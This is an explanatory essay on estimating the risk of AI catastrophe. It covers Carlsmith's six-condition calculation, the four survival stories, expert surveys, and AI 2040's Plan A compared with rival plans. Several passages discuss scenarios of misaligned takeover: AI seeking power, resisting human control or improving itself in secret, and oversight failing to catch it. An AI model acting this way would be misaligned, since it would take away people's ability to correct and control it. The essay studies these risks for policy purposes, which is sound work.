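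Even specialists can misstate what a percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events). In November 2025 its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of "slow" progress. A reader pointed out that the institute had actually asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording, in which the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid".

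The two readings can differ greatly. An expert who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will.

### Multiplying the conditions for catastrophe

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so analysts often break the question into parts. Carlsmith lists six conditions that would together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the six probabilities.

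| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
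| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the fifth condition only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity, and governments might finally act at that point. On the fourth condition, he expects smaller incidents to give some warning first but doubts that everyone would respond to them.

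Because the conditions' probabilities are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. A reader who accepts everything in the table but puts the third condition at 80 percent instead of 40 gets about 10 percent, twice the original result. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six conditions, and the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

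The product of these probabilities also leaves out some routes to disaster. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his conditions, but he does not count disasters caused by people misusing obedient AI.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could escape destruction by AI. They find four main ways:

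- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each has a weakness. AI attracts so much money and talent that a technical barrier would have to withstand a great deal of effort. A ban would have to hold in every country, although each would gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist human attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

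Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, as when a hazard passes through the holes in several slices of Swiss cheese. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's views, with these chances of success for each story:

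| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The philosophers put the risk at 5 percent or more. They argue that anyone who gives a lower figure has to be surprisingly confident. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is still a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. Alignment or oversight would then have to succeed at least 75 percent of the time to keep the risk to 5 percent.

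Two of their figures need correcting. The strong optimist considers survival about three times as likely as the pessimist does (99.99 versus 34.39 percent), not 6,561 times, which is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance, the risk of doom runs from about 32 to 81 percent, not from 24 to 81, because the lower end is 0.75⁴.

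The 5 percent here and the 5 percent in Carlsmith's table measure different things. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years instead of the decades to 2070, and they count misuse by terrorists as well as rogue AI. Carlsmith's figure would be too low if he missed a route to catastrophe, whereas theirs would be too high if they missed a way to survive. They suggest adding an entry for "other survival stories". If that entry had a 50 percent chance of success after the first four had failed, it would halve every number in the last column.

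### Correlated stages and long lists

Critics often object that the stages in such calculations are correlated. Whatever makes one safeguard fail, such as reckless competition between companies, will probably weaken the next one too. Both methods allow for this in principle, because each probability is conditional on what came before. But it is difficult for people to estimate whether a safeguard will fail as if they already knew that the earlier ones had.

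An invented example shows how much a shared cause of failure can matter. Suppose the world has a 50 percent chance of being "hard", in which case each of the four survival stories independently has a 90 percent chance of failing, and a 50 percent chance of being "easy", in which case each has a 10 percent chance. The probability that all four fail is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33 percent. Each story has a 50 percent chance of failing overall, so treating the four as independent and multiplying those chances would wrongly give 6.25 percent.

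The careless analyst didn't update the probabilities after each failure. If the first story fails, the world is probably hard, and the chance that the second also fails rises to 82 percent. If every earlier story has failed, the chance of failure is 89 percent for the third and 90 percent for the fourth. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives about 33 percent again.

The number of conditions can also distort the result. Many people hesitate to give any claim about the future more than 90 percent. If no condition gets more than that, the product cannot exceed 53 percent with six conditions or 35 percent with ten. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three conditions (65, 35 and 20 percent) and by turning it into a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. He still got about 5 percent each time, although he admits he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.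 However, a shorter list can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true.

### What surveys ask

Another approach is to ask many experts for their overall judgement. The result depends heavily on whether the question allows for good outcomes.

In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts put the chance that highly capable machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. The remaining probability, about two in three, covered outcomes from neutral to excellent.

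In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On a question covering outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, about 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Other questions, in several wordings, covered only catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one of them, about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority of high answers can raise the mean this far above the median.

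The same work describes a survey at Harvard University in which the audience of a public event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of this question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. AI's progress since 2023 may partly explain this figure, but so may self-selection, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event. The Harvard question covered only catastrophe, so attendees who expected either disaster or paradise could not report their expectation of paradise.

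The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent figures on good outcomes, from the LEAP survey of April and May 2026. In that survey, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. These are shares of people, not probabilities. If every expert thought a good outcome had a 55 percent chance, all of them might answer "positive", and the survey would report 100 percent.

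The same survey did collect probabilities for how large AI's effect will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11 percent that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The levels of this scale don't overlap and together cover every outcome, but they measure only the size of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. A golden age and a robot takeover could both belong at the top level, so an expert who gives that level 11 percent might have mostly good outcomes in mind or mostly bad ones.

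In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. We can't infer from this how likely they think a catastrophe is, either. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent may want a slowdown because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 30 percent may oppose one because they expect rivals to carry on.

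### Odds that depend on the pace of progress

The next LEAP survey, in May and June 2026, covered only harms, and the Forecasting Research Institute promised to ask about benefits in the following one. The institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) that experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

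| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This attaches a risk to each scenario without requiring anyone to say how likely the scenarios are. Readers can add their own estimates of that. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 25 percent chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 percent. If rapid progress had a 75 percent chance, the risk would be 8 percent. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still reach overall risks that differ by a factor of two because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

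A catastrophe of this kind differs from an existential one. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and AI could permanently take control without killing anyone. Comparisons in the press and elsewhere often overlook these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' overall figure of 2 percent by 2050 with a 25 percent chance of human extinction in the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Since extinction would kill far more than a tenth of humanity, the disagreement is, if anything, wider than the gap between the two figures.

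The institute now also publishes forecasts of catastrophe from a group of leading AI models. It considers the best of these models nearly as accurate as superforecasters. Their forecasts are quick to update but may not be very independent of human judgment, because the models learned from what people have written about the same risks.

More discussion does not seem to bring people's estimates much closer together. In one project, sceptics and people worried about AI each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the question of existential catastrophe by 2100. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, yet *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap of 22.7 percentage points between the typical sceptic's estimate and the typical worrier's. One of the best indicators the groups found that could be checked by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

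### The Metaculus workshop

Policymakers usually care less about the overall odds than about how far they could change them. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI specialists to estimate this. The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030:

- In "The Pause Perdures", society chooses to hold AI at about the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit.
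- In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls a single superintelligence, which helps to prevent rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems, life gets worse from about 2028, and few understand why.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly lets an AI improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The specialists identified and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers turned about twenty of the most important into questions, many of them conditional, such as how likely a dangerous development would be with and without a certain law.

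One of these laws would stop AI agents from calling on language models in ways that let them improve themselves. Participants gave it a 7 percent chance of passing by 2027. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90 percent without the law and 67 percent with it, so the overall chance is 0.93 × 90 + 0.07 × 67, or about 88 percent. If the law itself would cause this 23-point difference, a campaign that raised its chance of passing from 7 to 17 percent would lower the chance of self-improvement by 0.10 × 23 = 2.3 percentage points.

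That proviso matters because a conditional forecast is not necessarily a forecast of what a policy would cause. A country that passed the law might also have more cautious companies, so self-improvement would be rarer there even if the law did nothing. Strict laws may also look less useful than they are if governments mostly act after disasters, because such laws will then tend to appear in the most dangerous worlds. Participants, for instance, gave limits on computing power by 2025 a 30 percent chance if a moderate AI disaster came first, and a 10 percent chance otherwise.

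The sample was also small, averaging five or six people per question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the answers as fully authoritative. Metaculus published odds for the laws and events but not for the four scenarios.

### Can one just count the scenarios that end well?

Some writers on AI forecasting suggest looking at all the possible scenarios and asking how many end well. They object, fairly, that people argue over one frightening or hopeful scenario at a time. A critic can find a flaw in almost any single scenario without showing that the danger is small.

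But the count depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities, as with the takeover routes that readers can add to Globaia's plot. If AI systems either do what people intend or don't, one outcome in two is good. Without learning anything new about AI, a pessimist can split the second case into three kinds of failure and get one in four, and an optimist can then split the first into three kinds of success and get three in six.

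Measuring instead of counting doesn't remove the problem. Suppose all we know is that AI capability will double every one to four months, and that society can cope only if doubling takes at least two months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance of coping is two-thirds. We could also describe the same range as three to twelve doublings a year, and say that society can cope with at most six. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of coping is one-third.

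Counting outcomes gives probabilities for dice because a die's symmetry makes each face equally likely, but scenarios have no such symmetry. A better argument for pessimism is that a good outcome needs many things to go right at once, so one serious failure is enough to prevent it. That may be true, but the probability of a good outcome still depends on how likely each thing is to go right and whether failures tend to occur together. For example, two hundred ways for an AI system to go wrong could have a combined probability of 1 percent if its developers test for all of them, or 90 percent if they test for none.

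## How does AI 2040 compare rival plans for superintelligence?

To choose a plan that leads to a good outcome, a government needs to estimate where each option would lead. The AI Futures Project published estimates for five plans alongside *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its own plan is a deal between the US and China to slow down, and the four rivals range from sabotage to an all-out race. Each estimate comes with a scenario of what governments and companies would do. The researchers wrote these scenarios partly to test whether the plans made sense.

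### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny means testing a policy by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds and noting where the story stops being plausible. The name comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay that AI Futures Project researchers published while preparing Plan A. Making AI developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause is one policy that fails the test.

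The story starts in 2027, as *AI 2027* describes it. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is using Agent-4 to do its research 50 times faster and can't tell whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. Suppose Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, and then there might be no court left to award damages. If it shuts Agent-4 down, the Chinese company takes the lead. The law may have stopped a few risky products earlier, but the writer can't find a believable way to continue the story in which it solves this problem.

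Supporters of liability have two good answers. The first is that if the main danger is criminals who misuse AI, the courts will survive, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to add safeguards. The second is that liability was only ever meant to be one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both. The story shows only that liability can't be the whole plan for a world in which companies race to build systems they can't control, so it could still be a good law.

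Treaty scenarios tend to fail at a different point, because writers forget that countries which would otherwise be racing will look for a way out of the treaty. The researchers therefore ask at each step whether everyone in the scenario has already done what best serves their interests. Writing out the scenario also exposed a gap in their own draft. They wanted the US and China to pause before AI could outdo the best human programmers, but much of the technology to verify a pause didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the scenario, which changed what they want governments to do now.

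One reader of the essay objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The researchers allow for this, but they want the writer to explain why whenever someone in a story acts against their own interests.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The researchers compare it to the blueprint and cost estimate that a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but which aren't enough reason to hire the builder. They think perhaps the biggest risk of the method is psychological. Someone who has spent a year on one story finds it easier to imagine than any other, and so may overrate its chances.

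### The deal in Plan A

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for the Japanese consultancy Timewell, covers the scenario and its revisions up to October. In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the president proposes to China that both countries limit AI, and China accepts.

Neither country trusts the other, so the first steps are crude but easy to check. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop. Existing models keep serving customers, while devices in the data centres verify that nobody is training a new one. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power, and most of the world has joined a group called the Consortium.

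According to the scenario, 0.001 percent of the world's computing power at this point equals about 2,800 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), so 1 percent would equal 2.8 million. But by 2034 the world total reaches the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, and 2.8 million is about 0.005 percent of that. A hidden project that couldn't get new chips would fall far behind the open ones.

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

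- *Buy time.* Countries slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that AI is safe.
- *Total research transparency.* Developers publish almost all their AI research, including how they train their models. What customers do with the models stays private.
- *Diffuse AI broadly.* Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The US gets 35 percent of computing power and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent.
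- *Reversibility.* Progress comes from bigger data centres more than from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm that has leaked.

The rules depend on transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the main way the countries decide what to regulate. Once everyone can see how a company trains its models, rival companies and foreign governments can object to a dangerous method before anyone uses the resulting model.

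Reversibility depends on an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would fire first because both would be destroyed. Each country builds its new data centres where the other's military could easily reach them, China in Canada and the US in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the US and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to prevent their capture. In Mongolia, China moves to seize the American data centres, and the US destroys them. Both sides lose their new chips, ideally without anyone being killed.

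In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium pauses the growth of AI capability. Billions of expert-level AI systems then work on how to make superintelligence safe, while human testers and AI systems from other developers monitor them. If the problem is harder than expected, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In the story, it is solved by 2040. Regulators loosen the limits, and people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AI that they could no longer shut it down. The principle of reversibility therefore stops holding just before superintelligence arrives. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the story moves quickly to superintelligence in 2040 for narrative flow. He would give the AI systems until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

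### What Plan A stipulates and what it predicts

*Introducing Plan A* openly states its main stipulation, that the American government makes only good decisions. Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart the US when they have a reason to.

China's acceptance is therefore a prediction, and the researchers spent a lot of time on it. In AI 2040, Chinese leaders share American leaders' worries about lost jobs, social disruption and AI that nobody controls, but they also worry that they are losing the race. A tie that both sides enforce would be an improvement for China.

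AI 2040 also assumes that, without a deal, AI would take over AI research completely in 2030. When the project began, lead author Thomas Larsen saw roughly even odds of this happening by that year. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo now expects it sooner, with a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028. If he is right, AI could already be doing all the research when the president first proposes a deal in 2029. The deal could in principle come earlier, but governments would then have less time to develop the tools for verifying it.

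The US government also has to keep acting wisely: it must keep the deal going through the 2030s, pay people who have lost their jobs, and resist the temptation to cheat. To explain how it could, AI 2040 imagines AI forecasters so reliable that voters and politicians come to trust their advice about which policies will work. Alexander calls this the team's "excuse" for assuming the political will. That seems about right, since the forecasters explain how a country could go on governing wisely but not how it started doing so by 2029.

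### Plans B, C, D and S

The president in the story could have chosen differently in 2029, and the researchers wrote short scenarios for the main alternatives.

Plan D is a race in which the government regulates lightly and companies automate their own research as fast as they can, while spending at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. (Spending less on safety would be "Plan E".) By early 2030, AI can do all the coding and makes research on AI software five times faster. A year later the world has superintelligence, and this research is 10,000 times as fast as today. AI 2040 calls Plan D "atrocious" and doesn't expect companies to keep control at that speed. If a company did, its chief executive or the president could use obedient AI to become a dictator. Other nuclear powers might also go to war before the US became unbeatable.

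In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead by slowing down for at least a month to work on safety. In the story, the slowdown doesn't last. Competitors catch up, and the companies assure the president that they can devote 20 percent of their computing power to safety and still stay ahead of China. A stronger version, C+, adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months.

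Under Plan B, the US tries to gain time by sabotaging China's AI programme. It also merges the big American companies' AI work into one project under the president. Foreign governments ask how they can check what the project is doing and get no satisfying answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI and escalating towards war. AI 2040 warns that a real government might adopt the sabotage without the slowdown.

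Plan S, for "shut it all down", is a worldwide halt to AI development. Existing models keep running, but nobody may train stronger ones or look for better algorithms. AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Secret projects appear in many places, but they are short of talent, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

An earlier set of lettered plans comes from Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher who later wrote *Plan A* with five others. These plans differ mainly in how much time and support safety work gets. Greenblatt's Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C a company uses a lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves safety to a small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care about it, and in Plan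 E hardly anyone works on it. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

### Lifland's estimates

Eli Lifland compared the 2026 plans in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". Assuming that the US attempts each plan from early 2029, he gave Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding misaligned takeover and a 42 percent chance of a great future. For Plan D, his estimates were 25 and 10 percent.

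Plan A has an estimated 72 percent chance of avoiding misaligned takeover and a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. If a great future excludes misaligned takeover, that leaves a 28 percent chance of takeover and a 30 percent chance of a future that avoids takeover but isn't great. The chance of a great future once the world has avoided takeover is then 42 / 72 = 58 percent. The table gives the same breakdown for the other plans, using Lifland's estimates as Hamamoto reports them. Its second column shows the time from AI that can do all the coding to AI that could take over.

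| Plan | Time | Takeover | In between | Great future | Great future if no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 30% | 42% | 58% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 20% | 25% | 56% |
| C: company burns its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 15% | 10% | 40% |

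The split is approximate because Lifland's estimates are medians over better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The "in between" column also covers more than middling outcomes. It would include a permanent human dictatorship with obedient AI, since no misaligned AI took over, and might include a nuclear war.

Plan A has both the lowest chance of takeover and the highest chance of a great future. It therefore ranks first for anyone who considers the outcomes in between better than takeover and worse than a great future, no matter how much better or worse.

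By Lifland's numbers, a great future is 4.2 times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, mostly because Plan A is more likely to keep AI under control. Avoiding AI takeover is 2.9 times as likely under Plan A (72 against 25 percent). If takeover is avoided, a great future is about 1.5 times as likely (58 against 40 percent), and multiplying the two ratios gives 4.2. Spreading power and sharing wealth also help, but less than avoiding takeover.

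Lifland estimates that safety research gets 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A, which also gives it 200,000 times as much computing power. But the estimated risk of takeover falls only from 75 percent under Plan D to 28 percent under Plan A. Either extra research soon brings diminishing returns, or much of the remaining risk comes from things research can't fix, such as a government breaking the deal.

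Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. He is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

### Where the authors disagree

In AI 2040, individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70 to 81 percent for Plan A. Estimates for Plan D, the race, vary much more, with Kokotajlo at 10 percent and Greenblatt at 55 percent. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore lower the risk of takeover by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view but by at most 26 in Greenblatt's.

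They also disagree about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover under that plan at about 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. Greenblatt's figure is about as low as any author's estimate for Plan A, but it is higher than the 7 percent Greenblatt gave in 2025 for a ten-year slowdown. The estimates probably rest on different assumptions about how well governments and companies would carry out each plan.

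Five authors estimated, separately from these figures, how likely the plans are to be adopted. They gave 3 to 15 percent for Plan A, 8 to 15 for B, 8 to 25 for C+, 10 to 20 for C and 25 to 50 for D. A halt like Plan S counts under "other". All five consider Plan D the most likely, from Lifland at 25 percent to Larsen at 50.

The estimates are different in Kokotajlo's podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, where the chance of adoption is 5 to 20 percent and the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is roughly 15 percent. The interview's adoption figure is higher because it covers Plan A "or something like it", which is more likely to be adopted than Plan A alone.

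The second is partly a matter of definition. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and one bullet in six chambers is a 17 percent risk. AI 2040 estimates that AI takes over in 19 to 30 percent of attempts at the plan, but a takeover isn't necessarily a total catastrophe. Kokotajlo may also have had a well-run Plan A in mind, while Lifland's estimates cover clumsy versions too. As a single figure for the risk of takeover, the one from the supplement is the better choice because it comes with matching estimates for the other plans.

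### Would any government do it?

Many critics don't believe that the politics would work. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a common objection that nothing like this ever happens. He replies "Not with that attitude" and advises finding an alternative if the objection is true.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes a more specific objection. The reader doubts that politicians would connect AI with China at all, because superintelligence sounds absurd to them. The reader also asks why politicians who did come to believe in superintelligence would leave it to private companies, when the US government could take the companies over under existing law. In an election about AI, the reader adds, the candidate with the simplest and most dramatic promise might win.

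Alexander answers the general doubt by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. Some pressure for a slowdown did grow after July. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

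In August the authors partly conceded on the order of events, writing that it may be good to regulate American companies first and turn this into an international deal later. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and benefit from leaked algorithms. Their suggestions include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety work, and a rule that companies may automate their research only with models at least nine months old. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race considerably.

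On the figures in Lifland's table, each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.32 points, while each point that moves from Plan D to C+ raises it by 0.15. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore do more good than a campaign for the full deal if it could shift more than about twice as much probability. That seems quite possible, since domestic regulation needs an act of Congress, while the full deal needs China's agreement as well. Domestic regulation might also make the full deal easier to reach.

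### Would the deal last?

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia held for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Plan A's deal has to last about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, so even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. Using illustrative rates, a 2 percent risk each year gives the deal an 80 percent chance of surviving (0.98¹¹). The chance falls to 57 percent with a yearly risk of 5 percent, and to 31 percent with a yearly risk of 10 percent. Lifland's 72 percent should already allow for this, because it applies to all attempts at Plan A, including those that fail.

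In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gives two reasons to expect more from AI treaties than from nuclear ones. A country's AI might turn on it, whereas nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them. Superintelligence would also be much more useful than nuclear weapons to a president who wanted to become a dictator at home, so many Americans would have their own reasons to want limits. Both reasons depend on people believing in the danger, and a government that thinks it can control its AI will still be tempted to cheat.

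Cheating also gets easier with time. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that a longer pause gives a defector more time to build superintelligence in secret. The team calculates that a project with 1.5 percent of today's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and if ordinary university hardware could one day train a dangerous model, inspectors could not find every project. Transparency makes this problem worse because a secret project could read the published research.

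Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, worries about the chips that are legal under Plan A, which he compares to dry tinder. Under the plan, the world builds huge amounts of computing power and forbids its use for the most dangerous research, so developers could quickly switch it to that research if the rules break down. The scenario's own figures support his concern. The world's computing power grows more than 200-fold between the first year of the deal and 2034, starting from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s, so a race that restarted then would be far faster than the one the deal prevented.

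AI 2040 answers this with the data centres in Canada and Mongolia. They would work only if each side destroyed the chips before the other could use them, and if neither side had found a way to protect its own. Some researchers prefer a version of Plan A that limits the supply of computing power by building fewer chips, but lets algorithms improve. One of them thinks that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. It would also be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but can't see ideas. However, it would slow the growth that the plan offers everyone in exchange for waiting.

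### The economic figures

In the 2032 chapter, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in one year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so. The government charges fees for computing power and robots and pays most of the money to American adults as a "citizen's dividend". Each adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. AI 2040 calls this gap a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair.

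James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks growth of 50 percent in a year is "science fantasy". Even 50 percent over five years, or about 8.4 percent a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. Pethokoukis also doubts that people would accept a world in which only 12 percent of them have jobs.

The figures have changed considerably. When the plan came out, *Introducing Plan A* put the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The interview in late July mentions 8 percent of Americans in work by 2036–37, while the version that Hamamoto read in October has 17 percent in 2038. The authors say they are uncertain about all such numbers, but they are confident that AI will transform the economy and that governments could build enormous public funds from the proceeds.

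How much this matters depends on why growth might fall short. If growth is modest because AI's capabilities stay limited, there is no superintelligence to slow down and Plan A is unnecessary. But AI could become superhuman at research and persuasion while factories, permits and power lines hold the economy back. The danger would then be as great as AI 2040 describes, with much less money to compensate people who lose their jobs or to reward countries for staying in the deal.

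### Do stories lock in their assumptions?

Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objects to the scenario format. He argues that a scenario fixes its assumptions early, and that the flow of the story makes them seem more coherent than they are. He also fears that governments would gain too much power in the name of transparency, and thinks AI 2040 gives too little attention to Taiwan, where a large share of the world's chips are made.

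The authors replied that Plan A lets governments learn as they go and spreads power instead of concentrating it. They don't propose to nationalise AI companies. The US government already has strong powers over them, and transparency would let the public see how it uses those powers. The authors later softened the reply and withdrew two of its claims.

Krier's point about assumptions applies even more to the comparison than to Plan A itself. In the short scenarios for the rival plans, talks with China fail because the US won't allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A reader who prefers Plan A to Plan C is therefore judging both how long the slowdown lasts and whether the US accepts inspections. A plan with inspections but only a one-year slowdown might do fairly well, but nobody has written a scenario for it.

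The rival plans were also written by people who prefer Plan A. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) would like to see a large set of competing scenarios, because nobody has publicly worked out any other proposal in nearly as much depth. For now, Plan A's greater detail gives it more chances to impress readers, but also gives critics far more to attack.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises how countries ban training methods in the story. They ban a method if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The essay describes this as little more than a way for strong countries to use better information to push others around. One reply accepts that the US and China could slide into a more authoritarian version of Plan A but points out that the other plans have this problem too. That is true of Plans B to D,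 but it is less of a defence of Plan A against Plan S, under which there is much less new power to fight over.

### Why Plan S is a serious rival

AI 2040 says that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Plan S is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who lack expertise are less likely to botch it. A ban on training stronger AI is easier to enforce than a ceiling that rises every year. Plan S also avoids most of the dry tinder.

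People who think alignment is very hard have a further reason to prefer it. Plan A relies on expert-level AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Sceptics argue that any AI able to do the hard parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust with it, in which case the pause in 2035 would come too late.

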